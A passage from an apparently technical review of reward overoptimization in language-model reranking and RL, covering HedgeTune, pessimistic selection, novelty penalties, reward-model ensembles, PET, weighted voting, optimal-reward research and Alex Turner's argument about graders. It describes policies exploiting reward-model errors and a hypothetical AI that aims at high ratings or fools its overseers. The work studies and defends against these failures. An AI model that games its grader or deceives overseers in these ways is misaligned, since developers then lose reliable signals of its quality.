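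Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. It also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which would have reduced overoptimization even without new kinds of answers. But reward models trained only on the latest round's data also did far better than the first, with about the same amount of data. Training on the current policy's outputs therefore seems to help even without more data. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one, at least at the smaller size.

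Results were also most reliable when every round restarted from the original policy. Continuing from the latest policy carried its faults forward, and once that policy had overoptimized, later rounds with better reward models couldn't repair it. In the third and fourth rounds, the policy's average gold reward never rose above zero.

Wolf and colleagues studied training and didn't test reranking. Reranking should be an easier case for a refreshed reward model, because best-of-16 moves outputs at most 1.8 nats from the policy, so the candidates it picks resemble the answers the reward model has just learned from. PPO can move hundreds of nats away within a single round, and the refreshed reward models still diverged from the gold model at high KL. But refreshing the reward model may not improve reranking much if the policy has already lost most of its variety. Wolf and colleagues attribute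 the poor results of continuing from the latest policy partly to falling entropy, which a new reward model didn't reverse.

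## Ways to make selection tolerate reward errors

As a reranker's pool grows, the top-scoring output is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Backtracking can correct for bad scores on unfinished outputs, and a second reward model can sometimes avoid the first one's errors. A developer with one flawed reward model and a pool of finished answers can also weaken the selection, distrust unusual outputs, retrain the reward model, count how many samples agree, or train the policy for the selection step.

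### Weaker selection

Lowering N is the simplest way to weaken selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two alternatives.

*Soft best-of-N* applies the soft selection rule described earlier to N outputs. It returns each output with probability proportional to exp(r/c), so a larger c makes the choice depend less on the score r. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and c = 1, it returns the highest-scoring output 64% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 3% of the time.

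*Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. An output of rank u becomes (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)) times as likely as under the reference policy. If ranks serve as the rewards, the resulting distribution is almost exactly the one that training with a KL penalty converges to. At the same average reward, the two differ by less than 0.01 nats in their KL divergence from the reference policy. A developer can therefore imitate many penalty settings without training a policy for each. But best-of-Poisson still maximizes the proxy reward, and its true reward can also rise and then fall.

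According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once, so a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to look for another.

The theorem does not hold for every bounded true reward, although it is stated that way. Suppose the good outputs are those with proxy-reward ranks between 0.5 and 0.9, plus the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a good output 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-N if the average quality of outputs changes direction at most once as their proxy rank rises. That is plausible for a reward model that ranks ordinary outputs well and overrates some unusual ones, but a developer would have to check it.

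### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

To find the best setting, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank, from 0 to 1.
3. Solve for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change the average true reward.

For best-of-N, the third step means finding the N that satisfies

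∫ q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where q(u) is the average true reward at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs that the system returns. With weaker selection than that, a higher rank still tends to mean a better output.

Suppose an output at rank u has true reward q(u) = u − 0.5u^50. True reward then rises with rank up to about u = 0.94 and drops to 0.5 at the top. HedgeTune would choose N = 11, for an average true reward of 0.83. At N = 100, the average is 0.66.

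The true scores can come from people, from a stronger language model, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. Scoring a random sample of outputs is inefficient, because in best-of-100, 63% of the returned outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking, and a random sample of 1,000 includes only about ten outputs from that top 1%. A developer who wants to know what happens at large N should get true scores for extra outputs near the top of the ranking.

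Khalaf and colleagues first tested the idea on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy and true rewards identical except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with around 50 or more samples.

They then repeated the gold-model set-up of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuned soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-N curve and stayed there as N grew. When the proxy reward opposed the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy. A developer who is free to choose N can probably get much the same quality by generating fewer samples, which takes less compute than generating thousands and selecting softly among them.

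### Limiting how much any output can gain

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure its error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's outputs. The answer also depends on *coverage*, which describes how much probability the reference policy already gives to the outputs one would like to return. For a target policy π*, it is

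C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y)

where y runs over the target policy's outputs. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time and the target policy returns only its correct answers, in the same proportions, then C = 10. A smaller C means better coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method there are cases in which its true reward falls short of the target policy's by at least √C · ε/4.

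For best-of-N, they prove that the shortfall is at most on the order of

C/N + √N · ε

leaving out logarithms and taking rewards between 0 and 1. The first term covers the risk that the pool contains no good output, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so the average squared error among returned outputs can be up to N times ε². With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.1 at N = 4 and 0.5 at N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

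These are worst cases, in which the errors are concentrated in rare outputs that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also show that in the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), while other methods can achieve ε. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large.

Best-of-N has this problem because one number does two jobs. A large N is good for finding rare, high-quality outputs, and a small N is good for avoiding overrated ones. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each output the weight

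weight = max(0, (r − τ)/b)

The developer sets b, and the system computes the threshold τ for each prompt so that the weights average 1. The system then goes through the outputs in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It returns the first output it accepts.

Suppose a policy produces outputs that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and b = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The system divides each weight by 5, the weight for a perfect score of 1, to get the probability of accepting an output. It accepts outputs that score 0.6 with probability 20% and those that score 0.8 with probability 60%, so three-quarters of the outputs it returns score 0.8.

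In this example, selection can make an output at most five times as likely as before, however many samples the system draws. Drawing more samples only makes the system follow the intended distribution more closely.

With enough samples, the shortfall is at most on the order of

√C · ε + bC + ε²/b

Setting b = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the resulting guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor. This requires on the order of √C/ε samples, somewhat more than well-tuned best-of-N. It also requires knowing C and ε, which a developer can't measure without true rewards.

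Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows some of their results as the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | ARMO (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | ARMO (7B) | +16.2 | +21.1 |
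| MATH | Gemma (2B) | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| MATH | Llama (3B) | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The comparison favours the new algorithm, because it uses the best b for each case but an untuned N. Even so, many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than a single answer. Small differences were expected on tasks with right and wrong answers, since the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal there.

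### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

InferenceTimePessimism uses only the score, so it treats familiar and unusual outputs the same way if their scores are equal. Yu and colleagues, who measured the steep declines on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, find it too conservative. Their method, *caution*, lowers the score of each unusual output.

They take the internal features that a reward model computes for a response and train a small second network to predict them. The training responses are ordinary ones from the policy. The predictor should do well on responses that resemble these and badly on others. The system returns the response with the highest value of

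r(x, y) − w · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's features, P is the prediction, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that the reward model can be trusted on typical responses. Training the predictor takes prompts but no labels, and at inference the penalty costs about as much to compute as the reward.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K prompts and tested it on three benchmarks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

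| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and reduced the decline that followed. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response worked best. The penalty helped there mainly by overriding a reward model that was of little use for choosing responses.

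Formatting probably explains part of the gain. The reward model had ranked a wrong answer about Raymond's laundry first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer lacked the marked answer line that the prompt asked for, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked atypical. The penalty would presumably also lower the score of a correct answer reached by an unusual method.

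More accurate predictors were worse at detecting strange responses, because they predicted the features of those responses well too. The networks that matched the features most closely reached 78% to 80% accuracy at the largest N, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler ones. The choice of features also mattered, since accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75% when the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model.

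### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a second answer 1.8. Choosing by the mean selects the first answer, 2.0 to 1.8. Choosing by the lowest score selects the second, 1.8 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also selects the second, 1.8 to 0.

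With up to 12,500 samples, ensembles beat single reward models by about 30% in final true reward, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons had the wrong label. Ensembles were less effective in PPO training, where the two conservative rules needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality.

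Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a scale. Preference data don't fix the overall level of a model's scores, so one model could score every answer to a prompt far lower than the others do. Its score would then always be the lowest, and the other four models would not affect the choice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero. Taking the mean doesn't have this problem, since shifting all of one model's scores by a constant leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

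Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five copies of the older Google language model T5 from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

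Summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-N with a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose models differed in pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model also rated ensembles above single models.

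Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a chatbot, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

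Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members all extrapolate in the same wrong way when outputs are far from the training data. Their reranking tests used at most 64 samples, too few to move outputs that far, but if every member overrates lists, that would still affect which answer is chosen.

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers, small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters), or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. In one comparison it cites, ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. All of these designs start from the same pretrained network, so they may lose the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

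### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model by training it against best-of-N itself. Their method, PET, starts from a finished reward model and minimizes

[average score of best-of-N outputs − average score of reference outputs] + a · (preference loss)

In each round, PET samples answers, picks those that the current reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to lower their scores relative to ordinary ones. The preference loss limits these reductions. An answer keeps its high score if lowering it would make the reward model fit the human preferences worse, and loses it if nothing in the data supports it. PET needs no labels beyond the original preferences. Its guarantee assumes that the reward model could in principle represent the true reward, and that the preference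 data cover the kind of outputs a good selector would return.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with models of about 1 billion parameters. They used a larger language model to measure how often the selected summary beat a human-written one.

| N | Ordinary reward model | After PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

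PET beat the ordinary reward model at every N, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at N = 16 to 2.6 at N = 128. Results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at N = 128, so PET's advantage can't have come from preventing a decline. PET seems to have made the reward model better at ranking ordinary candidates. It is still untested at the large N where best-of-N starts to give worse results.

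The evidence of protection is better in PPO training. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons, while the one trained after PET won 40.8%. But with a KL penalty, an older remedy, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 40.2%, almost as many.

### Counting agreement among samples

When samples end in a short final answer, a system can use the number of samples that reached each answer as well as their reward scores. Reward-weighted majority voting groups the samples by final answer, adds up the scores in each group, and returns the answer with the highest total.

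Suppose one of ten samples gives the answer 12 and scores 0.95, four give 15 and score 0.6 each, and five give 18 and score 0.3 each. Best-of-N returns 12, and a plain majority vote returns 18. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer, which gives totals of 0.95, 2.4 and 1.5, so it returns 15.

A single overrated sample has little influence on a large vote. As the number of samples N grows, the vote converges to the answer with the highest product of frequency and average score, so a wrong answer wins only if the policy produces it often or the reward model consistently overrates it. If the policy usually makes the same mistake, voting will select that mistake.

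Fanconi and colleagues found that with 16 samples, weighted voting usually worked best. But with only a few samples, there is little agreement to count, and choosing by reward alone worked best.

Weighted voting needs positive scores on a sensible scale. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't affect best-of-N, but it would effectively turn weighted voting into an ordinary majority vote. Preference data don't determine this constant, so a probability of correctness is a safer weight than a raw preference score. Weighted voting also has no obvious equivalent for essays or open-ended advice, where no two samples give the same answer.

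### Training the policy for the selection step

Ordinary training aims to make each answer as good as possible, but if the system will later choose from 32 answers, the developer can instead train for the quality of the chosen one. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning. For each training problem, the system samples 32 answers, picks the one with the highest verifier score, and rewards the policy if that answer is actually correct.

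When the chosen answer is correct, the update raises its probability. The update also lowers the probability of any answer that the verifier would have scored higher, because such an answer would have replaced the correct one. The policy thus learns to avoid outputs that the verifier overrates, while the verifier stays the same.

With Gemma 2B on the MATH benchmark, this raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. Standard reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

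The gain depended on training the policy with the same verifier that chose its answers at deployment. Chow and colleagues also trained policies with a perfect verifier choosing the answers. This raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct from 60.0% to 67.0%, but when the learned verifier chose, these policies did substantially worse than the one trained with it. The policy trained with the learned verifier was not significantly more likely to include a correct answer among its 32, so its advantage came mostly from producing fewer wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. Replacing the verifier later could lose much of the gain.

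With a perfect verifier, variety matters most because one correct answer is enough. If the policy is wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N is 1 − p^N. With N = 32, cutting p from 95% to 94% raises this chance from 81% to 86%, while cutting it from 50% to 49% makes almost no difference. Training for selection therefore concentrates on hard problems and gains little from perfecting easy ones. In programming, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the chance of a correct solution among 16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while selection-aware training raised it to 67.1%.

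*InfAlign* (2024) applies the same principle to training with a KL penalty. Before training, it calibrates the reward and then transforms it to suit the selection method. For best-of-N, the resulting policies had win rates up to 3–8% higher than those from standard training. However, if the reward model overrates an answer, both training and selection will still favour it.

### Which remedies need true labels

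| Remedy | Data it needs | What true labels from deployment would add |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | Proxy and true scores for the same outputs | Required, unless another source of true scores is a good substitute |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Proxy scores | A well-chosen b |
| Caution | Prompts and the policy's responses | A well-chosen penalty |
| Ensembles | The original preferences | A check for shared errors |
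| PET | The original preferences and new samples | A check on the preferences' coverage |
| Weighted voting | Proxy scores and comparable answers | A check for common mistakes |
| Chow and colleagues' best method | True rewards on training prompts | A check that the gain carries over |

A developer without labels can still keep N small, use weighted voting where answers can be compared, combine several reward models conservatively, and train the predictor that caution uses on users' prompts. The published results for InferenceTimePessimism and caution are probably better than a developer would get without labels, because the researchers compared settings by accuracy on the benchmarks themselves.

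No method can find the best N from scores alone. Two deployments could have the same policy and reward model, yet the top-scoring 1% of outputs could be the best in one and all wrong in the other. A method that uses only outputs and scores would return the same answers in both, so it must fail in at least one. Ensembles and caution address this by assuming that errors come with disagreement and unfamiliarity, respectively. The first assumption can fail when the ensemble's members share an error, as they did with lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

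Checking a particular N takes fewer labels than estimating HedgeTune's full curve. A developer could sample 64 answers to each of 400 user prompts and label only the reward model's top choice among the first 4 and its top choice among all 64, which takes at most 800 labels. If the two choices differ in correctness on 10% of prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. This is small enough to detect a decline like the one on GSM8K, but a loss of one or two points could go unnoticed.

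## Whether a training reward has to be a correct goal

Research on reinforcement learning agents, much of it older than today's language models, shows that a designer sometimes gets better behaviour, by the designer's own standard, from an agent that pursues a goal other than the designer's. Ensembles, penalties and retraining are all based on the assumption that the best reward is the one closest to the true reward, and this research shows that the assumption can fail.

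### The optimal reward problem

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but the animals themselves find food, sex and exploration rewarding. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto used this example in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to ask where an artificial agent's reward should come from.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, separate two jobs that one reward usually does. The designer's *objective reward* evaluates the agent's behaviour. The agent's own reward guides that behaviour, because the agent tries to maximize it when it learns or plans. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the guiding reward that leads to the best behaviour by the designer's standard:

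R* = the reward R that maximizes E[U(h)]

Here h is the history the agent produces when R guides it, U(h) is the average objective reward over that history, and E averages over possible histories. The best R depends on the agent, so two agents with the same task may need different rewards.

If the objective reward is one of the candidate training rewards, the best candidate does at least as well as the objective. An agent with no limits gains nothing from a different reward, because it would already maximize the objective. So if a different reward does better, it must compensate for one of the agent's limits.

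### A bonus that suits only some planners

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel along a corridor from position 0 to position 6. Delivery earns 10 points and ends the job. Before each step, the robot compares all routes of up to L steps and takes the first step of the route with the most points. When routes tie, it chooses the quickest delivery and otherwise picks at random.

With L = 3, the robot can't see the delivery point from the start. It wanders until it reaches position 3, which takes nine steps on average, and then needs three more to deliver the parcel. The designer adds 1 point for every arrival at position 3. The robot now heads straight there, sees the 10 points ahead, and delivers the parcel after six steps in total.

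With L = 20 and no bonus, the robot would have taken six steps. With the bonus, its best plan from position 3 is to step away and back eight times and then deliver, for 18 points. After each step it again looks 20 steps ahead, so it keeps putting off the delivery and the parcel never arrives.

| Steps the robot looks ahead | Average steps to deliver, no bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | Never delivers |
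| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | Never delivers |
| 20 | 6 | Never delivers |

If the robot instead earns 1 point for each step toward the delivery point and loses 1 for each step away from it, pacing back and forth earns nothing, and every robot in the table delivers in six steps. This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding rewards that never changes which behaviour is optimal.

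Shaping of this kind can't help if the agent is wrong about what the best behaviour is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans thoroughly, but its model of the world doesn't record where it has just looked, so it expects food where it has found food before.

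| Reward that guides the bird | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently | 408.7 |

The best reward gave the bonus almost seven times as much weight as eating. Potential-based shaping would have left the bird stuck, because its behavior was already optimal according to its own flawed model.

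Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan, and searched for the best bonus at each depth. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird moved at random, or at depth 8 and above, where it could plan a route to any worm. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

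A guiding reward has to be balanced so that it doesn't distract the agent from its goal. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent had to open boxes to get food, and the best reward encouraged it to open them. Some other rewards made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat. Novelty bonuses can cause a similar failure called the noisy TV problem, in which an agent neglects its task to watch something random that never becomes familiar. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a version in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a novelty bonus draws the agent into risky behaviour called "dancing with skulls". Lidayan, Dennis and Russell have worked out broad conditions under which such side effects stay bounded.

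### Learned bonuses for Atari search

Finding a good guiding reward takes computation that the designer could have used for more planning. Bratman and colleagues found that searching for a reward can still be the better use of that computation, both in simple simulated tasks and in the board game Othello.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison on 25 Atari games. Before each move, the system simulated 100 possible continuations, each 100 frames long (less than two seconds of play). A neural network took the screen image as input and gave each action a bonus, which the tree search added to the change in game score. The researchers trained the network on up to 5,000 games, using only the actual game score to judge whether a bonus had helped.

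The bonus significantly improved the search in 18 of the 25 games. It also raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the researchers tested two other ways of using that time, doubling the depth of the search and doubling the number of continuations. The bonus beat the better of the two in 15 of the 18 games. The table shows average scores for four of the 25.

| Game | Game score only | Twice as deep | Twice as many continuations | With the bonus |
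|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |
| Centipede | 4,450 | 2,771 | 4,076 | 3,987 |

The comparison doesn't count the computation used to train the bonus. In Q*Bert, the bonus made up for a clear limitation of the search. When the character steps off the pyramid, it falls for a long time before the game registers a lost life. The learned bonus penalized the step that started the fall.

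A more common remedy for short searches is to add an estimate of future reward at the point where the search stops. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that, for many planners, changing the reward can produce any behaviour that such an estimate can, as well as some that no estimate can.

The Atari system maximizes its bonus while playing, so even a reward used at inference doesn't always have to match the true goal. But Guo and colleagues evaluated each bonus only at the search settings they had used to train it. A deeper search might find ways to collect the bonus without scoring, as the far-sighted robot did.

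### Rewards for a learner that keeps improving

A learner's limits change during training, and the best reward can change with them. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE* with a simulated robot arm that learns to open a cabinet. They compared three candidate rewards, including one that gave frequent credit for early progress and one that stayed close to the actual task. At several points in training, they copied the learner, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and measured how well the copies did the task.

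Early in training, these comparisons were unstable or favoured the early-progress reward, but later a different reward won consistently. Keeping the early winner throughout would have been a bad choice, so the researchers also tried switching rewards partway through.

| Reward schedule | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
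| Early-progress reward, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same, with a later switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The second row includes extra training to match the computation that the comparisons used. This extra training explains much of the difference in peak scores but none of the difference in final scores. Each row averages eight runs, which varied widely. On an easier ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the highest possible peak, so switching offered no advantage.

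In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, training with imperfect reward models that had wider score gaps initially worked better than training with the true reward. This seems to be the same effect in a language model.

Best-of-N doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so no other reward can choose better than the true one. Guided search is closer to the Atari case because it has to score unfinished answers, and in the 20-bit example it made wrong choices even with the exact expected reward.

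### Turner's argument about graders

The optimal reward problem assumes that an agent tries to maximize whatever reward the designer gives it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that training doesn't have to produce such an agent and that developers should avoid building one. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to take school seriously. She could raise a "value-child", who cares about working hard, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard.

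At first, the two children would behave much alike. But as evaluation-child gets cleverer, he can look for plans that his mother would rate too highly, and a good enough trick earns a better rating than any amount of work. To make him work hard, she would have to rate plans so that the highest-rated one he could ever imagine involves hard work, which Turner considers an extreme requirement.

The underlying problem is the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of several options tends to pick an overrated one, and the effect grows with the number of options. Turner thinks the curse is usually mild. For example, someone in a bad mood might reject the best of three research projects, but the loss is small. The curse becomes severe when a system searches a huge range of plans for the highest possible rating, because this search favors plans that the grader overrates.

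On Turner's account, rewards during training strengthen whatever tendencies led the AI to earn them. Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes diamonds and rewards it whenever it collects one. If the AI comes to care about diamonds, it will make plans for getting them, and the developer doesn't need a grader that can withstand every plan it might think of.

Turner also argues that the values don't have to be perfect. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, and it would survive losing one. An AI that values diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking would try not to fool itself, since a plan that only seems to produce diamonds leaves it with fewer. Turner offers this as a plausible story with open questions, about AI systems far more capable than the policies in most of the experiments above.

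### Replies to Turner

Other alignment researchers have disputed the contrast between training and grading because training can also reinforce a grader's mistakes. If the AI holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera and this fools the developer into rewarding it, training strengthens an interest in such pictures.

Experiments with language models support this objection. For example, the small policy that learned to write Python-like code didn't have to understand its grader to exploit it. A training reward can tolerate many random errors, but it needs to be robust to errors that the policy is likely to encounter and can learn to repeat.

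Another objection is that training may give an AI the wrong values. A developer who wants an AI to value diamonds might get one that likes pretty, transparent rocks and one day fills the world with quartz. It would pursue quartz as hard as evaluation-child pursues high ratings. Turner accepts that a superintelligent AI that cared mainly about something irrelevant would be a disaster.

The two failures still differ, because an AI with slightly wrong values has no reason to make them worse and may want to protect them from change, while an AI that wants high ratings gains whenever it widens the gap between a plan's rating and its quality. How much this difference matters depends on how close the instilled values have to be to the intended ones, which neither side has measured.

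Critics also point out that a grader can improve as developers use it. It could examine the reasoning behind each plan as well as the plan itself, and developers could make it more capable whenever they improve the system it grades, so it would only have to catch the tricks that the current system can find. But checking a plan may stop being easier than writing one when the plan is designed to exploit how the grader works. Evidence from reward models is mixed. When Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model on the latest policy's outputs, overoptimization shrank over four rounds but didn't disappear.

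### Where best-of-N falls

In best-of-N, a policy generates the answers and a reward model's scores determine which one is returned. An ordinary policy doesn't generate answers to maximize that score, so no part of the system is optimized to find the reward model's mistakes. But the system returns the top-scoring answer even when its score is high because of a mistake, so it is still subject to the optimizer's curse.

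The strength of the curse depends on where the candidates come from. Suppose a reward model ranks one kind of bad answer above all others, and an untrained policy produces such an answer once in a million attempts.

| System | How often it returns the bad answer |
|---|---|
| One answer from the untrained policy | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best-of-64 from the untrained policy | 64 in 1,000,000 |
| Guided search, choosing among 4 blocks 20 times | Anywhere from never to always |
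| Best-of-64 after training has raised the rate to 1% | 47 in 100 |
| One answer from a policy that knows of the error and wants a high score | Almost always |

Best-of-64 with an untrained policy is close to Turner's example of choosing among three research projects. It considers only a few ordinary options, so rare errors remain rare in the answers it returns. Even best-of-60,000 would return the bad answer on only about 6% of prompts. Guided search lacks this protection because its choices compound and its scores on unfinished answers can lead it toward the error.

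Small pools don't protect against common errors, though. Even without deliberate exploitation, the policy in the BigBench-Hard experiment often produced wrong answers that the reward model overrated.

If the policy has already trained on the same reward model, its answers are no longer independent of the score. Training has made high-scoring answers more likely, and reranking then selects from them. The policy still doesn't need to know that a reward model exists. Turner worries instead about a policy that can work out how its answers will be graded and aims for a high score. It could exploit an error in the reward model on its first attempt, so keeping N small would not prevent this.

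Learning about the grader isn't always harmful. Chow and colleagues trained a policy whose outputs would be selected by a verifier. Because true rewards guided the training, adapting to the verifier's weaknesses led the policy to give more correct answers.

If the reward model overrates a wrong answer and selection picks it, the user receives that answer, but the policy's weights don't change. If the developer then uses the selected answers as training data, as Uesato and colleagues did, the wrong ones become examples for the policy to imitate.
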